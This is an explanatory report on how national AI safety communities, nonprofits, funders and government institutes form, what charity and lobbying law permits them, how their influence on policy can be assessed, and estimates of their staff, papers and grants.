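# How national AI safety research communities and nonprofits form and influence policy

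## What a national AI safety community consists of, and what counts as influence

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Most organisations that use the term focus on severe or catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A national AI safety community consists of the university groups, research nonprofits, advocacy groups, funders and government bodies that do this work within one country. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test advanced models, and people from these communities have moved into posts close to ministers. Their presence is easy to see, but it is harder to establish whether they changed policy, because governments also tend to listen to people who already agree with them.

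An imagined career shows how the parts connect. A student joins a reading group at her university on the risks of advanced AI. After graduating, she takes a fellowship of a few months, during which a senior researcher supervises her first policy paper. A research nonprofit hires her because of that paper. Some years later, a minister hires her to explain what the test results of a new model mean.

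The later steps resemble Jade Leung's career. She helped found and lead GovAI, an AI governance research group, while it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and later led governance work at OpenAI, according to GovAI's profile, *Jade Leung*. By the summer of 2025 she was chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory. That August she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*.

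### The bodies and what they produce

The community calls the courses, fellowships, grants and shared offices that bring newcomers in "field-building". Its other organizations employ the people trained this way.

University centres train researchers and publish papers. A centre normally shares its university's legal status, which is charitable for most British universities and for private American ones. A research nonprofit does similar work outside a university. Its main product is technical or policy research, such as a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a memo on how a licensing scheme might work. An advocacy group mainly aims to change law, policy or public opinion, and it produces draft clauses, briefings for legislators, petitions and advertisements. Research and advocacy overlap in practice, because researchers who measure a dangerous capability often go on to recommend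 what to do about it. The label therefore depends on what an organisation mainly does. Funders pay for much of this work, and a good deal of the early money came through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources.

The AI safety institute is the newest type of body and the only one that belongs to the state. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the institutes that the UK, the US and Japan founded in 2023 and 2024. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Their work centred on testing models, supported by research, the development of standards, and cooperation with other governments and with industry. None had regulatory powers, so they could publish methods and findings but could not fine a company or block a release. The exception among comparable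 bodies is the EU AI Office, which both tests models and enforces the EU's AI law. Araujo and colleagues also noted critics' concern that institutes working so closely with companies may lose their impartiality. Some governments have since renamed their institutes. The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, reports that it also excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit.

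That exclusion relates to an old dispute about what the field covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that it should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The paper also presents evidence that many AI safety researchers in practice reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. The dispute matters because the definition of a field helps determine whom governments treat as its experts. A study of the "AI safety community" that counts only people worried about catastrophe will miss researchers who work on other harms from AI and may have talked to the same ministers.

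### What the law lets them do

US tax law sorts nonprofits partly by how much politics they may engage in. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a guide from the research service of the US Congress, describes the rules for charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), and social welfare organisations, which fall under section 501(c)(4). Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, and in return the organisation may lobby only to a limited extent and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) generally cannot offer its donors the deduction, but it may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and it may campaign for candidates as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. A research nonprofit usually takes the charitable form, while a group that mainly lobbies has reason to become a 501(c)(4). A group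 that wants the advantages of both can found one organisation of each kind.

"Lobbying" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, covering only contact with legislators, or urging the public to contact them, for or against legislation. An article that urges the public to react to a general policy position can count even if it mentions no bill. According to Chung, the definition generally excludes testimony that a legislature has officially requested, nonpartisan research, and approaches to executive agencies on matters other than legislation. A research nonprofit could therefore brief a federal agency on testing standards all year and have no lobbying to report, so a low lobbying figure on a tax return is weak evidence that an organisation stayed out of policy.

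One of two tests limits how much lobbying a US charity may do. Under the default test, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of the charity's activities. Venable's *Lobbying* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes this standard as vague. The IRS, the US tax authority, looks at all the circumstances, including volunteers' hours as well as spending, and a charity that fails the test can lose its tax exemption. Most public charities can choose a numerical test instead, under section 501(h). The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the allowance as 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000, and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A nonprofit that spends $10 million a year on its purposes may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying. At the rates Chung gives, no more than $162,500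 of that may go on appeals to the general public.

A charity pays a 25 per cent tax on any lobbying spending above its allowance, and it loses its exemption if it regularly spends more than one and a half times that allowance. Because the numerical test counts only spending, unpaid lobbying by volunteers doesn't use up the allowance, which suits an organisation with many student supporters. But under 2 per cent of eligible charities had opted for this test, according to a 2012 estimate cited by Chung.

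Private foundations face a stricter rule on lobbying than the charities they fund. They owe an excise tax on the money they spend on it, under a Treasury regulation that FindLaw reproduces. Rules on disclosing donors also vary by type of organization. A 501(c)(3) must give the IRS the names of its large donors, though a public charity can redact them in the copy it publishes. A 501(c)(4) must report the size of each large gift but, under regulations in force since 2020, need not name the donor even to the IRS.

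Charity law in England and Wales restricts a charity's purpose but sets no percentage limit on its campaigning. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, an organisation whose purpose is to change the law cannot be a charity, because neither the regulator nor the courts can judge whether a change in the law would benefit the public. A charity with another purpose may campaign for a new law as a means to that purpose. It may even put all its resources into the campaign for a time, provided that campaigning does not become its sole and continuing activity. For example, the commission would reject a group founded to oppose a new runway, but it would register an environmental group that opposed the government's airports policy as one activity among several. By the same reasoning, a body founded to get a frontier AI bill through Parliament could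 not be a charity, though it could still operate as an ordinary company. A body founded to advance research on AI risk could be a charity and campaign for the same bill.

The British definition of political activity is also wider than the American definition of lobbying because it includes attempts to change the policy or decisions of ministries and public bodies. In Britain, the agency briefings that an American charity need not report must be linked to the charity's purposes. Charities in both countries must stay out of party politics. The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that a British charity may also have to register with the Electoral Commission if its material could seem to favour particular candidates.

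### Three accounts of how experts gain influence

Political scientists have several explanations for why officials would take up the ideas of any of these bodies, and an investigator would look for different evidence for each one.

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international cooperation, described certain networks of experts as "epistemic communities". Their members may come from many disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In his account, officials who face a technical problem they do not understand turn to experts, who interpret the problem and help the officials work out where their own interests lie. The experts then make their influence last by taking posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. Haas expected experts to have the most influence when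 officials regulate something for the first time and have no firm views about it, which seems to fit AI in the early 2020s.

If Haas is right about a given country, officials there should have sought advice after a surprise or a failure. The experts' earlier papers and testimony should contain the causal claims that later appear in policy, and members of their network should have taken official posts. Policy should also differ between countries where the community was active and similar countries where it was not. Haas took one limit to the theory from G. John Ikenberry's study of the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, which found that the experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. If the same holds for AI, safety experts should lose influence as AI becomes a matter of party politics or industrial rivalry.

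AI safety does not clearly meet the definition. The dispute that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe is partly about which harms matter and how they arise, so what looks like one community from outside may be two with rival beliefs. An advocacy group with a lay membership does not fit the definition at all. The evidence for the theory is also limited. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. A single case in which experts were active and got their way does not show what would have happened without them.

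*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon's study of how issues reach the US federal government's agenda, gave luck and timing a larger part. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because an indicator worsens or because a sudden, visible event, which he called a focusing event, draws attention to it. In the policy stream, specialists circulate and revise proposals, often for years, and those that look workable and acceptable survive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A proposal has a good chance of adoption only when the three streams come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, which closes quickly.

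On this account, a proposal should have been written before the event that seemed to cause the law. New laws should cluster after elections and scandals, largely regardless of when the best research appeared. The same proposal should be attached to different problems in different years, and there should be many well-argued proposals that were never adopted. A research nonprofit that keeps a proposal ready would then affect what a law contains more than whether or when it passes. It should not get credit for an opportunity to pass a law just because the opportunity came at a convenient time.

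Somebody still has to bring the streams together. Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, money and reputation in a proposal and waits for a chance to get it adopted. Later scholars studied policy entrepreneurs as a subject in their own right, so entrepreneurship can stand as a third account. If an entrepreneur was responsible, the same person or group should appear at every stage, defining the problem, recruiting allies and supplying the text, and their work should have begun before there was any prospect of success. Adoption should be more common where such a person was active than in comparable places with the same problem and politics. The proposal should stall if that person leaves.

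This third account is the easiest to believe in hindsight, because successful campaigners write memoirs and funding applications, while equally energetic people whose bills failed seldom become case studies. Haas, who cited Kingdon's book among other work on policy networks, objected that most of that literature was descriptive and did not show how much such groups changed the outcome. The objection also applies to his own approach, unless researchers make the comparisons between countries that he asked for.

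### Influence as a difference

A group influences a decision to the extent that the decision differs from what it would have been without the group. Nobody can observe what the decision would have been without the group, so every claim of influence depends on inferring it.

A group influences a policy when the policy would have been different without it. Suppose a government decides in January to make developers of frontier AI report serious incidents, and officials start drafting a bill. In March an advocacy group that doesn't know about the draft calls for the same law. The minister meets the group in April, praises its proposal in May and introduces the bill in June. The group had access to the minister and agreed with the bill, but it had no influence, because the bill was coming anyway. If the group had instead persuaded officials at the April meeting to shorten the reporting deadline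 from thirty days to three, it would have had influence, but only over that deadline. An outsider who saw only the meeting, the praise and the bill couldn't tell which of these had happened.

Researchers on environmental policy faced the same problem earlier. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing on green groups and climate agreements, observed that studies of influence had often confused it with access, activities or resources. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that influence has occurred when a group intentionally transmits information that alters the behaviour of negotiators. The word "alters" rightly implies a comparison with what the negotiators would otherwise have done, but the definition is too narrow for AI policy because it only covers information. A fellowship programme that places its graduates in ministries supplies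 people, and a political committee supplies money, and either could change a decision without transmitting any information.

Influence also comes in degrees. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 50 to 60 per cent, and the bill passes. The campaign's influence was the increase of ten percentage points. If no campaign of this kind backfires, only about one in six of the bills that pass after one would have failed without it, but the campaigners behind all six will probably believe that they made the difference. Influence can also be underestimated, because a group whose bill fails may have forced a concession that nobody credits to it.

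Haas described his recommended method for such cases as simple but laborious. The researcher identifies the network's members and their beliefs, follows what they did, looks for their effect on officials at several points in time, names the credible outcomes that their work ruled out, and considers other explanations for what the officials did. Political scientists now use a close version of this method, called "process tracing", in which they follow a decision step by step and check rival explanations at each step. In the incident bill example, a dated draft from February would settle the question.

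Leung's appointment shows how the test applies in practice. She reports to the Prime Minister, so she plainly has access. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July. Somebody else would presumably have filled the post if she had declined, so the influence of her appointment is the difference between her advice and that person's, to the extent that the government acted on that difference.

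### The routes from a group to a decision

Groups try to make a difference to policy in seven main ways. Each leaves records that an outsider can check, but those records alone cannot rule out the rival explanation typical of that route.

| Route | What the decision-maker gets | Records | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Clauses ready for use | Successive drafts, correspondence with legislative staff | The sponsor's office would have written much the same |
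| Testifying | Expert answers on the public record | Hearing transcripts, witness lists | The committee invited witnesses who shared its view |
| Supplying staff | Expertise inside the office | Appointment notices, career histories | Another recruit would have given the same advice |
| Supplying tests and reports | Measurements that officials lack the means to make | Citations in official documents | Officials cited the report to defend a choice already made |
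| Open letters | A sign of who agrees, and how many | Signatures and dates | The event behind the letter moved officials too |
| Public campaigns | A sign that voters care | Polls, petitions, letters to legislators | Opinion shifted for other reasons |
| Election spending | Help, or a threat, at the next election | Filings with election regulators | The money went to candidates who already held the view or would have won anyway |

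A group's legal form makes some routes to influence easier to use than others. An American charity can supply tests and reports almost freely, and it can testify when a committee asks it to. Offering a legislator the text of a bill usually counts against its lobbying allowance, and a campaign asking the public to write to Congress counts against a smaller allowance for public appeals. A charity in England or Wales can do all of these things in support of its charitable purposes. Charities in both countries are barred from spending money on elections. In the United States, that spending goes through 501(c)(4) organisations or super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

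## Counts of organisations, staff, papers and grants

No government or professional body keeps a register of AI safety organisations. The available figures come from people in or near the field, who counted staff, papers and grants from public websites and databases. Some reused each other's lists, so two counts may agree because they share a source.

### Staff

McAleese (2022) estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers. About 300 did technical research, and about 100 did other work such as policy and advocacy.

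Stephen McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025. He found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He guessed how many people at each one worked on AI safety by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. His totals were 68 active technical organisations with 620 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with 489, or roughly 1,100 FTEs in all. A second copy of his post lists 67 technical organisations with 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with 500. Corrections may explain part of the difference, as one reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

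McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his technical data for 2010 to 2025 and found yearly growth of 24 per cent in organisations and 21 per cent in FTEs. His rounded totals imply faster growth since 2022. In three years, technical FTEs rose from about 300 to 600 (26 per cent a year) and non-technical FTEs rose from about 100 to 500 (71 per cent a year).

The difference arises partly because the curve covers fifteen years, and the field grew slowly for the first ten. The curve also starts too high, which makes the fitted growth rate too low. McAleese had no staff numbers for past years, so he gave every organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in his data for 2010, the year the company started. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, compared with about 50 in the model, and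 McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

The 71 per cent growth rate is probably too high. On the 2025 list, 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted only 100. Those organisations probably grew, but his 2022 list probably also missed many of them. If all 294 FTEs were already there in 2022, growth since then would have been about 18 per cent a year. The true rate for policy and advocacy work could be almost anywhere between 18 and 71 per cent.

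A 2026 database of the field's history shows 24 new organisations in 2024, the most in any year, and 7 in 2025. This seems to support the picture of rapid growth, but it is not independent evidence because the database's compiler took new organisations from McAleese's list. The drop in 2025 may not be real, because new groups take time to get noticed.

Readers who knew particular organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley counted about 18 technical FTEs there, compared with McAleese's 10. The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with AI safety in their names, and that many academics work on the subject outside AI safety organisations. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs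 worked on the risks of very advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad centres.

McAleese accepted most of this. He agreed that he had used the number of people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and he offered to lower the Leverhulme figure and add groups he had missed. He also wrote, under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that he suspected academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism. Another reader noticed that the figures McAleese gave in 2025 for past years were higher than those he had given in 2022. The reader estimated that if later revisions were similar, the current technical figure of 600 people would rise by 50 to 100 per cent, to between 900 and 1,200. McAleese attributed part of the increase to his new assumption that organisations had always been their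 present size.

The figures for AI companies are especially uncertain because companies don't publish how many people work on safety. McAleese inferred that 40 FTEs did technical safety work at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, based partly on the research each had published. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate and suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which is compatible with McAleese's numbers.

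Newer figures exist for parts of the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grant-making platform, lists 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Together they have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's total for the whole field, so the next headcount will depend heavily on whether it includes trainees.

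### Location

McAleese didn't sort his organisations by country. The table places each of the 45 non-technical ones where it has its main office.

| Main office | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 180 | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 146 | 30% |
| European Union (the AI Office) | 1 | 50 | 10% |
| China | 4 | 35 | 7% |
| France | 2 | 19 | 4% |
| Switzerland | 1 | 10 | 2% |
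| Several countries, or unclear | 6 | 49 | 10% |

Two thirds of the staff are in the US and the UK. The UK has about four times as many per capita as the US, and correcting the Leverhulme figure would lower that ratio only slightly.

Canada and Australia don't appear, although both have groups that work on policy or bring people into the field. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave $580,236 over two years to Good Ancestors, which campaigns in Australia for measures against catastrophic risks from AI. It also gave 359,100 Canadian dollars to Trajectory Labs for AI safety offices and events in Toronto. Neither group is on McAleese's technical or non-technical list. His search evidently worked better for large, well-known organisations in London, Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area than for small groups elsewhere, and in a small country a group of five may make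 up most of the community.

### Papers

A separate project classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to place each paper, based on its title and abstract, in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

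| Conference year | Safety papers as a share of the total | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold. It is a better guide than the number of papers because the conferences grew more than fourfold over these years. The 2026 event database used a different method, a keyword search of preprints that counts each paper once. Its count also rose, from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025.

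Both results depend on what counts as safety research. The conference project classed fairness research separately, which settles by definition the dispute that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. The researchers admit that the line between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy, and they published the model's reasoning for every safety paper so others can check it.

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold, while McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled. People outside the dedicated organisations probably wrote most of the new papers. The project's researchers tested this by searching the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers named at least one. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, which suggests that McAleese's suspicion about academia is right,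 though the researchers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations.

Many more researchers could therefore advise a government on AI safety than those who work at the listed AI safety organisations, though these counts don't show whether officials consult them. Conference papers are also a poor measure of policy research, because policy researchers mostly publish reports and briefings. Only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers were about policy and governance, while 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

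Authors credited Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers. The next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was credited in 10.

### Grants

The 2026 event database lists 79 itemised grants and public programmes from before July 2026, worth $763.6 million in total. Its compiler kept them separate from the yearly totals that some funders publish, to avoid double counting, and left out about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups.

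Open Philanthropy accounts for $176.8 million of the total. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its yearly spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021. Most of the 2017 spending was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

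The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed since 2019 by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, accounts for another $144 million. The database counts all of the fund's giving, including money for causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted that year's 89 recipients using the descriptions on their websites, and estimated that $28.2 million to $30.6 million of about $34.3 million went to AI work. The fund seems to have spread its money more widely in earlier years, so the $144 million probably overstates its AI spending by more than the 2025 figures suggest.

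The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the third well-known funder, though it gave far less than people expected. It pledged about $160 million at its launch in February 2022. Named AI safety grants in the database total $18.7 million through August of that year, and estimates of the full amount run to about $32 million. FTX collapsed that November, payments stopped, and some grantees had to return money they had already received.

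### Whether governments overtook philanthropy

The compiler of the event database concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The named government items add up to $339 million:

- the UK's AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, $159 million
- ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, $74 million
- Canada's institute, $36.5 million
- the US National Science Foundation, $20 million
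- Australia's institute, $19.7 million
- the US institute, $10 million
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, $10 million
- the EU AI Office, $9.8 million

Over the whole period, philanthropic grants come to $415 million and a fund backed by AI companies to $9 million, so governments have still given less than philanthropists. The comparison changes when each period is counted separately. The next table combines the compiler's totals for each period with the launch dates of the government programmes.

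| Period | Government | Philanthropic and corporate |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2021 | none | $187 million |
| 2022–2023 | $145 million | $97 million |
| 2024–June 2026 | $194 million | $141 million |

On these figures the claim holds, since governments gave nothing before 2023 and more than half of the money afterwards. But many of the government entries are budgets that ministers announced, some of them covering several years (five for Canada and four for Australia), while the philanthropic entries are mostly grants that funders actually made. The British figure is also not purely public, because it includes the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers, according to Manifund, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation.

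More seriously, the database misses most of the recent philanthropy. SFF gave about $59 million in 2024 and 2025, which leaves at most $82 million in the database for all other private donors between January 2024 and June 2026. Yet Coefficient Giving's public grant lists show $409 million for 2025 alone, though they include one fund for catastrophic risks in general. The database also lists a total of about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, but Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI a single grant of $2.6 million for it in November 2023.

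Manifund's figures for eight private funders in 2025 add up to about $566 million, with a little double counting where one funder gives through another. Government money in the database since 2023 totals $339 million. Adding two years of the British institute's running budget, at about £50 million a year, would bring that to roughly $464 million, still less than the private funders gave in 2025 alone. Governments did become a major second source of money in 2023, with Britain supplying $233 million of the $339 million.

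Funding probably shifted further towards private sources in 2026. The 13 funders in the bulletin expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion that year, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

These forecasts can change substantially within a few months. In the summer, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. That estimate was double the first-half increase in a running total on Longview's website. By November the forecast had fallen to $200 million. Over the same months, the forecast for SFF rose from $30 million to $64 million.

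Manifund also runs Trace, a much larger database, which at its launch covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003, including some for other causes. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, and that Manifund itself estimated donations by funders that don't report them. Trace is the better place to look up a particular grant, but its total is only as reliable as those estimates.

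### The missing $55 million

According to the compiler's summary in the event database, funding for AI governance rose about 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. It was $1.5 million in 2020, $3.6 million in 2021 and $10.3 million in 2022. The summary has no figure for 2019.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The compiler elsewhere calls this the largest governance grant of its time, but it can't be part of the series. Spread evenly, it would add $11 million to every year from 2019 to 2023, yet the figure for 2020 is only $1.5 million. If all of it were counted in 2019, that year's total would be three times the total for 2023, and the series would peak and then fall.

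The likely cause is that the compiler separated itemised grants from funders' yearly totals. The governance series appears to come from a breakdown of yearly totals that placed CSET under another heading or left it out. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly related to AI governance, and marks CSET among the 22 where governance made up more than 90 per cent of the work. The list gives no amounts, so it confirms the classification but not the $55 million.

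When CSET's funding is spread over its five years, governance money rises a little over twofold, from about $12.5 million in 2020 to $29.4 million in 2023, whereas the original series rises twelvefold, from $1.5 million to $18.4 million. Open Philanthropy made its biggest investment in Washington policy research more than three years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, although the original series makes the growth look like a response to ChatGPT. This order fits Kingdon's account of policy, in which specialists work on proposals well before an event makes officials want them.

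### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in the bulletin's 2025 column and about 54 per cent of the expected total for 2026, but some of the other funders also draw on the fortune of Moskovitz, its main donor. He joined SFF as a second donor in 2026 and paid for $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. He also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer fund to which Tallinn promised $10 million. An organisation with grants from all three funders may therefore have only two donors behind it.

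Open Philanthropy is an important donor in several countries. Besides funding the groups in Australia and Toronto, it gave $2 million to Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. In Britain, it made grants of £563,600 and £640,000 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, which runs a shared office for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* also records $2.5 million for GovAI. Because the same American funder helped to build these national communities, they are not independent cases for comparison.

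A single organisation can depend just as heavily on one funder. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile that draws on US tax filings, lists $13 million in grants for 2023 and 2024 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million of it, or 71 per cent.

Suppose a new group of six people has few reserves and a budget of $1 million, with $700,000 of it coming from one funder's one-year grant. If the funder doesn't renew, the group has to let most of its staff go within weeks, because other donors usually can't decide that fast. Its director will therefore spend part of the year on the renewal, and will find it easier to start projects the funder already understands, even if the funder asks for nothing. Other donors may also read a refusal from the largest and best-informed funder as a judgement on the group's quality,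 so losing one grant can make the next one harder to get.

A funder's decisions may have little to do with the grantee. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance varied a good deal from year to year, partly because it depended on how much staff time the funder could spare, according to its review of those grants. SFF's 2026 applicants waited from 22 April, when the main round closed, until 30 September for an answer. The round was officially estimated at $14 million to $28 million but ended above $60 million, according to Manifund, so applicants could hardly have planned around it. SFF also withdrew one recommendation after the announcement because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. Other grantees who comment on AI in public will have noticed, although a donor is entitled to make that choice.

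The collapse of FTX is an extreme example of the risk of relying on one funder. Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit in Berkeley, received $6.6 million from the exchange's charitable fund in July 2022, four months before the collapse. Redwood also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year, whereas a group backed only by FTX would have had no other funding.

Some organisations now deliberately seek several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces more than $30 million for the research nonprofit from a group of donors, and links the money to independence in its research and to surviving changes in the funding climate. The Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together, received $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $450,000 for it in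 2025 and 2026. AI companies also pay for some outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Company money reduces dependence on one donor but raises a different question about independence, which critics have also raised about philanthropic money.

Dependence on one funder also affects what a count of organisations means. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, with a list of ideas it wants to fund and grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. If the number of organisations jumps in 2027, the increase will partly reflect this one funder's decision, so it would not be good evidence of wider public or scientific concern.

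### From size to influence

Part of any correlation between the size of a country's AI safety community and the strength of its policies comes from how the communities are counted. McAleese's lists include government bodies, so a country that founds an institute also enlarges its community. The UK has a large community for its population and founded the first institute, which fits the idea that experts bring about policy, but the institute itself accounts for 25 of the UK's 146 non-technical FTEs and another 50 on the technical list. Across all countries, 85 of the 489 non-technical FTEs work for the British, American or EU bodies.

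Policy can also cause a community to grow, so removing government staff from the counts wouldn't solve the problem. Funders like to give where officials already want to listen, and researchers move to cities where a government is hiring. Founding dates help a little, because GovAI and the Cambridge centres existed years before the British institute, so the institute can't have caused them. But a prime minister with the same interest in AI might have founded the institute without them.

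Spending is also a poor guide to influence because a grant can push policy in a direction the donor considers wrong. Open Philanthropy made this point about its governance grants. It was unsure, for example, whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would lower catastrophic risk or raise it by favouring countries with weaker safety standards. In its worked example, a grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If the same grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value falls to 20, though the two grants would look identical in a database.

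A grant record reveals little about a grant's effect on policy, as the funder's favourite precedent shows. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations supported a task force on the collapsing Soviet Union. It produced a report on Soviet nuclear weapons by Ash Carter, later US defence secretary, and others. Carnegie's president arranged for the authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later called the report's effect on him and his colleagues astounding. Within the year, Congress had a bill, which Carter had helped to draft, to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

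It is unclear how much this modest grant contributed to one of the most admired security programmes in American history. According to a footnote in the same account, Carter and William Perry, another former defence secretary, recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. After the meeting, Carter and three of the aides stayed behind to write the legislation. The foundations' money may have improved the bill, sped it up or won over other senators. A historian would need to see what the aides had written before that meeting to find out which.

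## Studies of how members are recruited and connected

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied how people came to work on AI safety and why many of them give governments similar advice, which headcounts don't show. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines the social, intellectual and organisational practices that built the community and keep it going.

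They call it an "epistemic community", but they use the term more loosely than Haas did. They mean a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas also required shared beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy aim, so a group with no policy aim could still fit their definition.

### Four places where beliefs spread

The researchers first looked at whom the FTX Future Fund supported. They then examined four "sites". A seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, lists these as web forums and career advice; forecasting; research papers; and prize competitions. Each can draw in newcomers and carry the community's beliefs towards government.

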